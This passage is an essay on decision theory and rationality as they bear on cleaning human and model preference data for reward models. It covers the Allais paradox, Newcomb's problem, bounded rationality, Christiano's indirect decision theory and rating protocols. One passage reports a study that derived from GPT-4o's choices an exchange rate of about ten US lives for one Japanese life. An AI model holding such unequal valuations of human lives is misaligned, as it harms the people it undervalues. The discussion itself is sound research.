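Many people prefer L1 to L2, because L1 makes them rich for certain. The same people often prefer L4 to L3, because if they will probably get nothing anyway, they may as well try for the larger prize. No utility function fits both choices. Set the utility of nothing at 0, and write v for the utility of $1 million and w for the utility of $5 million. Preferring L1 to L2 means that

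v > 0.89v + 0.10w, so 0.11v > 0.10w

Preferring L4 to L3 means that

0.10w > 0.11v

These contradict each other whatever v and w are, and the table shows why. L1 and L2 have the same prize in the 89% column, and so do L3 and L4, so under independence that column must not affect either choice. Without it, the choice between L1 and L2 is identical to the choice between L3 and L4.

One reading is that people make a mistake. They give a 1% chance of nothing more weight when comparing it with a certainty than when comparing it with a 90% chance of nothing, although the 1% is the same in both cases. The axiom is not refuted because many people choose this way, just as arithmetic is not refuted by common mistakes. *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory*, a 2025 post by Jessica on a statistics blog, argues more generally that decision theory is a benchmark for consistent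 choice, intended to identify departures from it.

Buchak thinks that the axiom is at fault. In her view people may reasonably care about the worst that could happen, as well as about the average. Her risk-weighted theory adds a function r that turns the probability of doing at least so well into a weight. For three outcomes with utilities u₁ ≤ u₂ ≤ u₃, the value of a lottery is

u₁ + r(chance of at least u₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(chance of u₃) × (u₃ − u₂)

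If r(x) = x, this is ordinary expected utility, as *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) points out. A cautious person might instead have r(x) = x², which gives less weight to gains that are not certain. Suppose the three prizes have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. L1 is then worth 1 and L2 is worth 0.99² + 0.10², or 0.990, so she prefers L1. L3 is worth 0.11², or 0.012, and L4 is worth 2 × 0.10², or 0.020, so she prefers L4. Her choices show the Allais pattern even though she follows a rule exactly. Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg doubt that the theory still handles the case when a million dollars is itself treated as a gamble on how life will go afterwards. Buchak answers them in *Replies to Commentators* (2017).

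There are other ways to defend the Allais choices. Getting nothing after turning down a sure million may be worse than just getting nothing, and *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) shows that the choices satisfy independence if the outcome includes what the chooser gave up. Buchak warns that such redescription needs limits, because without them any set of choices could count as consistent. The philosopher Isaac Levi instead attributed the pattern to a failure of completeness. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) concludes that the choices alone don't reveal which assumption has failed.

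How a developer should clean preference data depends on which reading is right. Suppose that 60 of 100 raters show the Allais pattern when they compare pieces of financial advice that carry different risks. If the pattern is an error, the developer can show each rater her two choices side by side and ask her to reconsider, or treat the conflict as noise. If Buchak is right, the 60 raters have told the developer how much they care about bad outcomes. Deleting their answers would leave a reward model fitted to the 40 who weigh risk differently, and the policy would learn to give advice that most of the raters think reckless. It would be better to keep the answers and fit a model that includes r. Since philosophers haven't settled the matter, deleting the answers automatically is hard to defend. Asking raters to reconsider takes little effort, and a rater who stands by both choices after seeing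 the conflict is much less likely to have been careless.

### Whether trained models have coherent preferences

Language models now supply many of the ratings that people used to give, so the coherence of their judgements matters too. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders and repeated the questions, then fitted a utility to every outcome. Their statistical model resembles Bradley–Terry but uses normal distributions and lets some utilities be more uncertain than others.

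Fitted utilities predicted held-out choices better for larger models. The largest models had cyclic preferences in fewer than 1% of randomly drawn triples of outcomes, compared with the 25% expected from coin-flipping. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the expected utility of its outcomes. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

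The main results on pairwise choice have held up in newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure on seven of them, with outcomes concerning religion, animals, countries and policy. Fitted utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices on average, and the models passed checks for transitivity, though the paper reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also found high transitivity, and every model it tested satisfied monotonicity, roughly the rule that more of a good thing is better. The models were less reliable at ignoring features of a question that should make no economic difference.

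Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, ran a harder test, which gave worse results. They objected that one can nearly always fit some utility function to a fixed set of choices, and that values should extend to new cases. They took outcomes from the earlier study and turned each into a ladder of seven versions, from least to most desirable. After checks by people and by another model, 100 ladders remained. They then had models choose between each step and each of 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times per pair. If a model chooses step 4 over some outcome half the time, it should choose step 5 over that outcome at least as often. A ladder passes against a given outcome only if the model never chooses a higher step less often than a lower one.

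Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of these sequences passed. When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the higher one 97% of the time, so misreading the ladders does not explain the failures. Coherence did not consistently increase with model size. Among OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models with reasoning switched off, the smallest passed 25% of the time, the middle one 54% and the largest 41%. With reasoning on, they passed 58%, 74% and 59% of the time. The models did worst on personal freedom and religion, where people also disagree, and best on outcomes about life and species.

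The test is strict in that a fall from 50% to 48% at one step fails the whole sequence. Smooth rising curves fitted the data well on average, so many of the failures were probably small dips. The test is also lenient in that a model passes if it makes the same choice at every step. This may have helped the highest scorer, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on, which passed 80% of the time but showed a significant upward trend in only 58% of sequences, the lowest share of any model. Both sets of findings can be true because outcomes drawn at random are usually far apart in value, so a model can rank them without cycles and still choose inconsistently between neighbouring steps of a sequence. Comparisons between good answers to the same prompt are probably more like those between neighbouring steps.

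Numerical judgements are even less consistent. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models for numerical judgements of a person's preferences among flights, apartments and hotels. An agent might ask for such a judgement by asking how much the person would pay. The models' answers contained large inconsistencies that no single utility function could reproduce. This is a problem for reward modelling because a policy trains on the size of the gaps between scores as well as on their order.

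A model's preferences can be coherent and still be alarming. Mazeika and colleagues used GPT-4o's choices to calculate an exchange rate of roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They could do this only because the choices were orderly enough to fit a curve.

### Using violations to check ratings

If a rater prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, her preferences form a cycle, and it is a good idea to show her all three answers together. She may have misclicked, judged one pair on accuracy and another on tone, or picked at random because she couldn't rank two of the answers. Her explanation is often more useful than the corrected label, since a change of criteria suggests that the question should be split. The developer should look for cycles within each rater's answers, because majority votes can form a cycle even when every rater is consistent.

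When two judgements conflict, the axioms do not determine which one to change. Buchak adapts an example from the statistician Leonard Savage, in which a car buyer will add $200 to the price for a radio but wouldn't pay $200 to install one in a cheaper car that came without it. The buyer could resolve the conflict by changing either choice. To know which choice was the mistake, someone has to find out how much the buyer really wants a radio.

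Checking for cycles also misses most mistakes. Suppose that three critiques have a true order and a rater gets each comparison wrong 10% of the time, independently. She makes at least one mistake in 27% of such triples, but only 9% of triples form a cycle. The other two thirds of the faulty triples form no cycle, because reversing two neighbours in the true order produces a different but consistent ranking. The check is even worse at catching systematic mistakes, since a rater who ranked all the critiques backwards would never produce a cycle.

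## How far a few principles of rationality can go

When a rater contradicts herself, at least one of her judgements seems to need changing, but the contradiction doesn't show which. A fuller theory of good reasoning might settle that. If good reasoning follows from a few principles, a developer could write them down and check each judgement against them, much as Lean checks a proof. Otherwise, a model has to learn good reasoning from cases that people have judged.

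### Momentum and fitness

In 2018 the AI researcher Richard Ngo coined the term "realism about rationality" for the view that a simple, powerful theory can capture reasoning and intelligence. Ngo explained it by comparing momentum with evolutionary fitness. Physicists can describe momentum with precise equations and prove things about it. Fitness is just as central to biology, but no biologist can write a simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms of its traits. For example, a thick coat helps a fox in the Arctic and harms it in a desert, and how much it helps depends on the fox's other traits and on what else lives there. Realists expect rationality to resemble momentum, while Ngo, at the time, expected it to be more like fitness.

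Ngo listed nine claims that seem natural to a realist, and several matter for judging answers. Realists tend to think that there is an ideal decision theory, and that a given body of evidence makes one degree of confidence objectively right, even for a reasoner with limited computing power. They also tend to think that some moral reasoning is correct in the way mathematical reasoning is, and that contradictory preferences are very bad even if they never cause harm. Ngo did not say that all nine claims were false. Someone could accept a few and reject the rest, so the list describes an attitude more than a theory.

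An argument between Ngo and a friend illustrates this attitude. Ngo thought that evolution had given people a jumble of moral intuitions, and that it was fine if some of them conflicted. The friend replied that nobody can just accept a contradiction, any more than they can accept that 51 (3 × 17) is prime because it feels prime. Ngo answered that morality is more like taste in food. People may want their tastes to be consistent, but a strong enough taste can outweigh that wish. If the friend is right, a rater who contradicts herself has made a mistake that the developer should look for. But both of her ratings may be accurate reports of what she values if Ngo was right, and deleting one would then lose information.

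One of Ngo's critics objected that when a person's intuitions conflict about what to do, she still has to do something, and whatever she does resolves the conflict. A policy likewise always has to give some answer, but it could resolve many such conflicts without following any principle short enough to write down.

Ngo later decided that the essay had put the point badly, and by 2020 he preferred to say that the disagreement is about how much the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence can teach us about the AI systems people will actually build. Some organisms are fitter than others, but the idea of a perfectly fit organism makes little sense. Similarly, one reasoner might be better than another without there being a perfect reasoner. This restatement suits reward modelling well because comparisons need only a better and a worse answer, whereas deriving a standard from ideal rationality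 also requires the ideal to exist.

### What people could do with a theory

Abram Demski replied that research on the foundations of rationality does not depend on realism. Demski thinks rationality is probably closer to fitness than to momentum. But the theory of evolution was well worth finding, because it explains a great deal about living things even though it contains no formula for the fitness of a particular fox. A theory of rational agents could be worth finding for the same reason.

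Another reply is that fitness is a more precise concept than Ngo allowed. It has a simple definition, roughly the expected number of descendants, and biologists use it in mathematical models. But they have no simple description of any one organism. Similarly, no short equation gives the coastline of Africa, but general laws of planetary physics limit the shapes continents can take. A theory of rationality might apply to all possible reasoners in the same way, even if each actual reasoner is complicated.

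This is a good defence of looking for a theory, but it also implies that the theory would be of limited help in marking answers. Marking a critique of a philosophical argument depends on the details of that argument, just as drawing a particular stretch of coast takes more than knowing the laws that all coasts obey.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, asked how much people can build on a theory. Engineers can put many layers of software on top of logic gates because each layer behaves almost exactly as described. Theories of management can also be useful, but mainly for what they directly describe, because errors accumulate as layers are added. If each layer works as described 99.9% of the time, and failures are independent, ten layers all work 99% of the time. If each works 80% of the time, that falls to 11%. Shah expected theories of rationality to remain too imprecise to support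 many layers, and Demski accepted this as a better statement of their disagreement. *Something like realism about rationality* points out that Ngo's original case was closer to the claim that there is no such theory to discover.

The search for one is called agent foundations. Alex_Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, describes it as an attempt to understand real-world agents using almost entirely mathematical methods, and compares it to early computer science, where Alan Turing worked out what computers can and cannot do largely without experiments. One critic responded that computation may be unique in how neatly it can be formalised, and that people have intuitive ideas of many other things that nobody has managed to formalise. Alex_Altair replied that the aim is to apply the theory eventually, but that after more than three years of work there was not yet a theory to test.

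In a 2025 comment on that essay, Ngo changed position, endorsing something very close to rationality realism and writing that people should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. This change is some evidence for realism, because Ngo had named the view and doubted it. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo also holds that the principles of agency are "scale-free", so evidence from economics and politics can improve technical work on AI alignment. But Ngo thinks that the best existing candidates for a theory of agency, including expected utility maximisation, are not fully satisfactory. Even a developer who agrees with Ngo's later view currently has no agreed principles to check ratings against.

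### Evidence from brains and machines

In *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010) asked whether efficient algorithms for general intelligence follow from simple principles or have to be a collection of special-case tricks. They found evidence for both.

One argument for simple principles is that some learning algorithms fit in 100 lines of Python and, given unlimited data and computing power, predict any source of data at least as well as any other computable predictor. Complex learning also arose separately in cephalopods, crows, parrots, elephants and primates, which suggests that it is fairly easy to evolve. Larger brains go with greater intelligence, both among humans and across species, as one would expect if adding more of the same machinery helps. That pattern would be surprising if intelligence were a list of unrelated tricks, like the Manhattan phone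 book, where no simple edit to the first half produces the numbers in the second.

The "No Free Lunch" theorems count against simple principles, because they imply that a learning algorithm can beat another only by being better suited to the world it is in. People also see and navigate very well but struggle with long mental arithmetic, as if they were stretching specialised abilities to cover new tasks. Salamon and colleagues still concluded that the evidence weakly favoured simple principles.

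Language models have since provided evidence for both sides. Developers train them largely by a simple, general method of adjusting a network until it predicts text well. But the trained network contains billions of numbers that nobody can read as a list of principles. Its abilities are also uneven. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue against placing AI on a single scale of intelligence, because it combines superhuman capacities in some domains with subhuman ones in others. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* (If Anyone Builds It) still maintains that intelligence can be understood in principle, but compares today's AI to alchemy rather than chemistry.

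The principles of learning may therefore be simple even if what a system learns is not. That would help people who want to understand intelligence, but developers would still have to collect judgements about particular cases, because even a perfect learning rule contains nothing about condolence letters or moral philosophy.

### Newcomb's problem

Decision theory offers the best chance of writing the principles down because its candidates are short and exact, but they conflict with one another. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick made famous.

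A woman faces a clear box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1 million or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. Yesterday a predictor guessed what she would do, and put $1 million in the opaque box only if it expected her to take that box alone. Its guesses are right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make.

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
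|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | nothing |
| She takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory treats her choice as evidence about what is in the opaque box. Taking utility to be equal to money,

value of one box = 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

value of two boxes = 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

so she should take one box. Causal decision theory counts only what her choice can bring about. The million is already there or it isn't, and nothing she does now will change that. If p is her probability that it is there,

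value of one box = p × $1,000,000

value of two boxes = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

so she should take both, because that is worth $1,000 more whatever p is. The conflict does not depend on a nearly perfect predictor. By the evidential reckoning, one box is better as soon as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

People who favour taking one box point out that about 99 of every hundred people who do so become millionaires, compared with about one of every hundred who take both. It seems odd to call a choice irrational while envying the people who make it. People who favour two boxes answer that the predictor has decided to reward a certain kind of person. Each one-boxer left behind $1,000 she could have taken, and a friend who could see into the opaque box would have told her to take both, whatever was in it.

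The evidential principle looks much worse in another hypothetical case, where smoking is harmless but a certain gene causes both lung cancer and a liking for cigarettes. Declining a cigarette would be good news, since it would suggest that a person lacks the gene, but it would not change whether she has it. It seems silly to give up a harmless pleasure just to get good news. Defenders of evidential theory reply that a person who notices her own craving already has evidence that she has the gene, and that smoking adds nothing to this evidence.

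Under functional decision theory, a newer proposal, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, including in the predictor's model of it. The agent therefore takes only one box in Newcomb's problem and may smoke in the gene story. But applying the theory requires deciding when two processes run the same procedure, which is far from clear when one is a person and the other is a rough psychological profile of her.

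The coherence axioms can't settle the dispute between one-boxers and two-boxers, because both sides can accept all of them and assign the same utilities to the same sums of money. They disagree about whether the probability of the million should depend on the choice. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms don't answer that question, since they apply to lotteries whose probabilities are already given. Comparing how much each rule earns isn't enough either, because a different predictor could pay a million dollars to people it expected to take both boxes, and two-boxers would then earn more.

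The DTBench benchmark separates questions that the theories settle from questions they leave open. Redwood Research built it to test how well models reason about Newcomb-like problems, in which an agent's decision gives evidence about what similar agents, such as copies of itself, will do. According to Epoch AI, it has 537 multiple-choice questions, mostly written by the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld. Of these, 407 have objectively correct answers, and the other 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether a model recommends taking one box, and don't count towards the score. Random guessing would score 40% on the 407 questions, so a model that scores 70% is halfway between guessing and a perfect score. Because a second expert independently checked every answer, its creators believe a score close to 100% is possible.

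A question with a correct answer might ask what evidential decision theory recommends if the predictor is right only 60% of the time. Taking one box then has an expected value of $600,000 and taking both has an expected value of $401,000, so a short program could mark the answer. Choosing a theory therefore gives something close to a formal specification. Whether the woman ought to follow that theory is a question about attitudes. Epoch AI does not score attitudes, and only records how often a model's answers match what evidential decision theory recommends.

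Ordinary preference data can blur this distinction. If 55% of raters prefer an answer that recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, training a model hard on their choices can give it a firm opinion that only a narrow majority favored. It would be better to ask raters which answer argues best for its conclusion and treats the other side fairly. Raters who disagree about the boxes can still agree that an answer misdescribes causal decision theory.

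The dispute matters in practice to researchers who expect AI systems to deal with one another. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) lists unresolved issues that include whether it is rational to consider non-causal links between one's actions and their outcomes, and how decision theory should apply to agents with limited computing power.

### When nobody can follow the rules

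Even an undisputed standard can be impossible to apply in practice. In chess, the best move is one that leads to the best result a player can force. This defines good play exactly, and a program with unlimited time could apply it. But chess has more than 10^40 positions, too many for any program to work through, so strong programs use learned estimates of which side has the better position.

Reasoning about ordinary matters has the same difficulty. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak used truth tables to show how quickly a simple demand for consistency becomes impossible to meet. A truth table for n independent beliefs has 2^n rows. With 100 beliefs, a computer checking a billion rows a second would need about 40 trillion years, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe. More efficient methods avoid much of this work in many cases, but a person would have to check far more than 100 beliefs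 in far less time.

Herbert Simon introduced the term bounded rationality for a standard that real reasoners could meet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Simon wanted to replace the perfectly rational agent of economics with behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity organisms actually have. In his account, people "satisfice", meaning they set a level that would be good enough and take the first option that reaches it.

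The statistician Leonard Savage saw that the problem affects the ideal theory itself. Suppose a woman will win $10 if she correctly names the millionth digit of π. The definition of π determines that digit, so the axioms of probability require her to be certain of it. If she treats all ten digits as equally likely, she is incoherent under the theory, though this is sensible if she has no computer. Guessing would win her $1 on average and computing the digit would win her $10, so computing is worthwhile only if it costs less than $9. Savage wondered whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, and suspected that the attempt would lead to paradox. One difficulty is that she may also have to estimate the cost of the computation, which adds to the cost of thinking.

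Resource-rational analysis, an approach in cognitive science, builds that cost into the standard. It ranks ways of thinking by

value of a procedure = expected utility of the choice it leads to − cost of running it

so a quick rule of thumb can beat a careful calculation. Computer scientists have a similar idea. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, found no single definition of a rational agent in their field, but they describe four goals that the computer scientist Stuart Russell distinguished. A perfectly rational agent maximises expected utility with every action. An agent with calculative rationality would eventually find the best action, perhaps too late to use it. An agent with bounded rationality satisfices, as Simon proposed. A bounded optimal agent does at least as well as any other agent could with the same computing resources.

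Bounded optimality has a definition short enough to satisfy any realist about rationality, but what it requires depends on the machine and the environment. The best way to judge essays in five minutes probably differs from the best way to judge them in five hours, and a different set of essays may call for different shortcuts. Biological fitness is very similar, in that it has a short definition but no short formula. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi add that bounded optimality is often hard to achieve in practice.

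The ideal theory is still useful despite these limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a normative standard, against which to assess performance, from a prescriptive theory, which recommends what a particular kind of reasoner should do. Peano's axioms are the standard for arithmetic, but six-year-olds would learn little arithmetic from hearing them recited. Similarly, a developer could use the axioms of rational choice to look for faults in a set of ratings without asking raters to reason from the axioms. The raters need advice that suits people with ten minutes for each answer, and the developer can find out which advice works only by trying it.

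### Coherence and good reasons

A rater who ranks every critique backwards can be perfectly coherent and still unreasonable. Philosophers therefore distinguish structural rationality, which is having attitudes that fit together, from substantive rationality, which is responding correctly to reasons. The axioms of rational choice concern structural rationality, but a reward model for philosophical critiques has to learn mostly substantive rationality.

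In *Rationality Through Reasoning*, John Broome treats rationality as a set of requirements on how attitudes combine. For example, rationality requires that if a person believes she ought to do something, she intends to do it. She can comply by forming the intention or by giving up the belief. Requirements of this form rule out combinations of attitudes but do not determine which attitude to change.

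Niko Kolodny doubts that people have any reason to be coherent as such. In his view, someone with incoherent attitudes always has at least one attitude that her reasons don't support. The fault lies in that attitude, and a person who responded correctly to all her reasons would also be coherent. If he is right, a cycle in a rater's preferences only indicates that her reasons don't support at least one of them. The developer should then look at the grounds for each judgement, and would gain nothing by making the ratings consistent in some arbitrary way.

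Alex Worsnip argues that coherence and responding to evidence are distinct and can conflict. For example, a rater at the end of a long shift might work out, correctly, that a critique refutes its target. Her supervisor then shows her figures suggesting that raters as tired as she is get most such questions wrong. The critique still supports her conclusion, but the figures support the belief that she has reasoned badly and has no good grounds for that conclusion. If she follows both pieces of evidence, she will believe that the critique succeeds and also that her evidence does not show this, which is incoherent. Kolodny could reply that the figures weaken her grounds for believing the critique succeeds, so her evidence as a whole does not support both beliefs.

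If Worsnip is right, a developer who insists that the tired rater's answers be consistent may lead her to withdraw a correct verdict. It would then be safer to record her verdict on the critique separately from her estimate of her own reliability. Neither philosopher offers a short test for whether a consideration is a good reason. Worsnip thinks the most promising account of substantive rationality appeals to the reasons a person's evidence gives her, but that this idea is hard to make precise. So for critiques and essays, developers still depend on people who can recognise good reasons in particular cases.

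### Leaving the theory to reflection

If nobody can yet write the principles down, a developer might define good decisions as the ones people would approve of after enough thought. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from comparisons, makes a proposal of this kind in Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*. It starts from a definition of what a person values:

U(w) = how good she would judge a possible world w to be after idealised reflection

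A powerful AI system could then choose the action a with the highest expected utility,

E[U(w) | do(a)]

But this expression already contains a decision theory. Someone has to say what probabilities to use and what it means to suppose that the system does a, which is just what the two sides in Newcomb's problem disagree about. Christiano therefore applies the definition to actions directly:

U′(a) = how good she would judge the action a to be after idealised reflection

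The system then chooses the action with the highest expected value of U′. Nobody has to decide between causal and evidential decision theory in advance, because the person would work that out during her reflection. While it is uncertain what she would conclude, the system acts on its best estimate.

Christiano admits that this "feels like a bit of a cheat", but thinks the feeling is an illusion. The system still has to work out which actions are good, which is a computational problem, but the developers avoid committing themselves to a philosophical theory that might be wrong. Actions may even be easier to judge than possible worlds, which are enormous and might take so much thought to judge that the person doing it would become someone very different. One objection is that the reflection would have to be powerful enough to foresee the consequences of each action. Christiano replies that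 it only needs to be as wise as the AI system, since consequences that the system cannot anticipate could not guide its choice.

Newcomb's problem is a good test of whether the proposal removes the difficulty. Suppose that a system is unsure which theory the person would accept after reflection, and gives probability q to the evidential one. If she would then score each action by its value in dollars, one box leads by $979,000 on the evidential reckoning and trails by $1,000 on the causal one. The system should take one box if

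979,000q > 1,000(1 − q)

which is true whenever q is above about 0.1%. It would take one box even if it were 99% sure that she would end up a causal decision theorist. But if she would instead score the right action 1 and the wrong action 0, it should take one box only if q is above 50%. Her opinions about the boxes are the same in both cases. The answer depends on how her scores under one theory compare with her scores under the other, and the definition of U′ does not fix that.

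The rule of maximising the expected value of U′ is also a piece of decision theory. A person who came to share Buchak's view of risk would not want the system to average over her possible conclusions this way. The developers could leave this question to reflection as well, but the system would then need a rule for acting while it was unsure of the answer. At some point they have to build in a rule that nobody has reflected on ideally. This is less of a commitment than choosing a complete decision theory, and a sensible rule might do little harm, but the developers would still be assuming some decision theory in advance.

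Most of the difficulty then lies in specifying "idealised reflection". Someone has to decide how long the person reflects, whom she talks to, and in what order she hears the arguments. These details would not matter if every reasonable version of the process led her to the same conclusion, but assuming this is close to accepting one of the claims on Ngo's list, that idealised reflection converges in a way that depends little on morally arbitrary factors. If she would settle on one box after hearing the evidential arguments first and on two boxes after hearing the causal arguments first, then whoever designs the process chooses the answer. So Christiano's proposal avoids having to write down the principles of rationality, but it still depends on some of what realists believe being true, at least for the questions on which the system will act.

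Christiano also argues that a capable AI system probably won't calculate a value for every possible action, since it also has to decide what to think about. Maximising expected utility over possible worlds might be a useful principle for organising all the system's parts, but it is unclear whether maximising U′ could serve the same purpose. Christiano considers this uncertainty the best reason to study decision theory now, though a weaker one than people often assume.

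The same idea gives a usable account of error in ratings of critiques and essays. A rating is mistaken if the rater would withdraw it after thinking longer and hearing the best arguments against it. A developer can observe only the beginning of this idealised process, by giving some raters a week with an item that others judged in ten minutes. The developer can also vary the order of the arguments. If raters who hear them in different orders come to agree, the first impressions they gave up were probably mistakes. If they remain divided according to which argument they heard first, more reflection of that kind will not produce a single standard for the reward model to learn.

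## Collecting judgements: whom to ask and what to ask them

Developers cannot yet use a theory of rationality to grade an essay or a critique, so they have to ask people, and the answer can depend on whom they ask. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 other college-educated readers compared excerpts by human writers with excerpts by language models. When the models worked from prompts alone, the trained readers preferred the human writing for quality by about eight to one, while the general readers preferred the models' writing. A reward model fitted to all these readers' judgements, with each reader weighted equally, would mostly reflect the preferences of the larger group.

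The trained readers also agreed with one another more. Kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 0 when raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. On quality, kappa was 0.41 among the trained readers and 0.08 among the others. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) likewise reports that experts agree much more closely than crowd workers on news summaries.

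Experts' higher agreement with each other is a good reason to prefer their judgements when a craft has standards that people learn through training. It is a weaker reason when the work is meant to please ordinary readers, who may agree less only because their tastes differ. The public is also better to ask when ratings count partly as votes, as they may on disputed moral questions.

Expert verdicts can also change as models improve. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), experts judged the human text better written 82.7% of the time when the models worked from prompts. The figure fell to about 38% after fine-tuning on an author's books, perhaps because fine-tuning removed the clichés and awkward phrases that had let experts recognise machine writing. A reward model fitted to the earlier verdicts might have learned to penalise clichés and little else about good prose.

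### Conclusions or arguments

Experts are less help with questions they disagree on, such as whether utilitarianism is true. Cooper and colleagues therefore had raters judge single arguments, because they think people can often assess an argument about a philosophical question even when they can't settle the question.

Arguments are easier to judge when the rater can see what the other side has already said. Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism, roughly the view that the right act is the one that does the most good overall. Bob could reply that it conflicts with common intuitions about cases such as the trolley problem, where saving several people means killing one, or that it runs into trouble when infinite amounts of good are at stake. Supporters and opponents of utilitarianism can agree that the first objection is more central, that the second is harder to dispute, and that the second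 hardly matters if Alice was only discussing finite cases.

Cooper and colleagues support the thesis by pointing out that philosophers have settled few of their large debates, yet both sides often recognise the same arguments as important. This is suggestive, but people can agree that an argument is important and disagree about how strong it is. The ratings are a better test. Raters with opposite views on whether one critique's conclusion was correct still came to agree closely on how strong the critique was.

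They had less success where an argument rested on an intuition. One text in the dataset claims that poverty doesn't reduce people's freedom, only their ability to use it, because only interference by others makes someone unfree. According to one critique, it is odd to call a person unfree to walk if their government removed their legs at birth, but not if they were born without legs. Four raters gave this critique overall marks of 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78, and still differed widely after discussing it. A critique may also simply deny a disputed premise, such as that God exists, and the rater then has to judge the conclusion after all.

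The 951 critiques in the paper address 442 texts and received 1,458 ratings. Language models wrote about half the critiques. The dataset has since grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 texts, with 2,140 ratings, according to Epoch AI.

### Comparisons or ratings

Raters are usually asked to compare answers because people compare more consistently than they give marks, but a comparison doesn't record whether either answer is any good. Comparing the two Aunt Dahlia critiques would have given the same result if both had been bad and the second only slightly better. The raters' marks of about 0 and 1 give more information.

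Ratings are less precise than they look. When two raters' marks for strength were both between about 0.2 and 0.8 and differed by less than 0.3, Cooper and colleagues sometimes found no concrete reason for the difference. Near the ends of the scale, even the difference between 0.01 and 0.1 usually had an explanation.

A developer can turn ratings into comparisons and keep some of the extra information. Cooper and colleagues do this when they score models. If people gave two critiques of the same text marks of a and b, with a higher than b, a model that ranks them the wrong way round gets a penalty of

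a − b

The penalty for reversing the order of two critiques is 0.90 if they were marked 0.95 and 0.05, but only 0.02 if they were marked 0.45 and 0.43. The smaller penalty is sensible because a difference of 0.02 may be noise. The method needs at least two critiques of the same text, and only 279 of the 442 texts in the dataset have them.

Developers can also ask raters for both scores and comparisons. For *SCURank* (2026), raters scored two summaries of an article from 1 to 5 on faithfulness, conciseness and completeness, then chose the one they preferred overall. A developer can then check whether the three criteria account for the choice. If raters often prefer the summary with the lower scores, they must care about something the criteria leave out.

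### One score or several

Cooper and colleagues asked for six separate marks and an overall one, each from 0 to 1. For the two critiques of the Aunt Dahlia argument, the three raters gave these marks:

| Dimension | What the mark measures | "The first premise contains an ought" | "The second premise contains an ought" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the text depends on the claims under attack | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
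| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims | 0, 0, 0.1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Correctness | How much of the critique is true | 0.2, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can tell what it means | 1, 1, 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 |
| Dead weight | How much of it adds nothing to the case | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one point | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered | 0, 0, 0.05 | 0.95, 1, 1 |

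The bad critique is clear, concise and aimed at the right target. Its only faults are that it is wrong and refutes nothing. A developer who simply averaged the six dimensions, counting the absence of dead weight as a merit, would give it about 0.67. The raters' instructions avoid this by starting the overall mark from

strength × centrality

which is 0 or 0.1 here. The product estimates how much a reader who found the original text convincing should lower her confidence in it. Raters then adjust the mark for insight, clarity and errors.

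Multiplying also removes a disagreement that has little to do with quality. One critique of approval voting, a system in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, is that it forces voters to think strategically. A rater may see this as a weak attack on approval voting as a whole or as a strong attack on a less important claim about it. The four raters gave the critique very different marks for strength, but the products ranged only from 0.21 to 0.34.

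Under the instructions, raters also should not reward mere persuasiveness. A critique that only reports that most philosophers reject a view gets 0 for strength. If a text is ambiguous, raters should mainly consider the plausible reading on which the critique does worst. Raters for many other datasets answer a different question. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) reviews 103 datasets of rated arguments and finds particular interest in rhetorical effectiveness, probably in part because online forums supply ready-made ratings of how persuasive a post was. A policy trained on those ratings would learn to persuade people, whether or not its arguments were sound.

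Giving separate marks takes time. Cooper and colleagues took about 5 to 15 minutes to rate even a short text and critique. That is reasonable for a thousand critiques, but a developer who needs a hundred thousand judgements may have to ask only one question for each.

### First reactions or judgements after discussion

The raters first worked without seeing one another's ratings. When their ratings of a critique differed widely, they discussed it, and a rater who had overlooked something could add a new rating. The dataset keeps both the original and the new rating, so a developer can see what the discussion changed.

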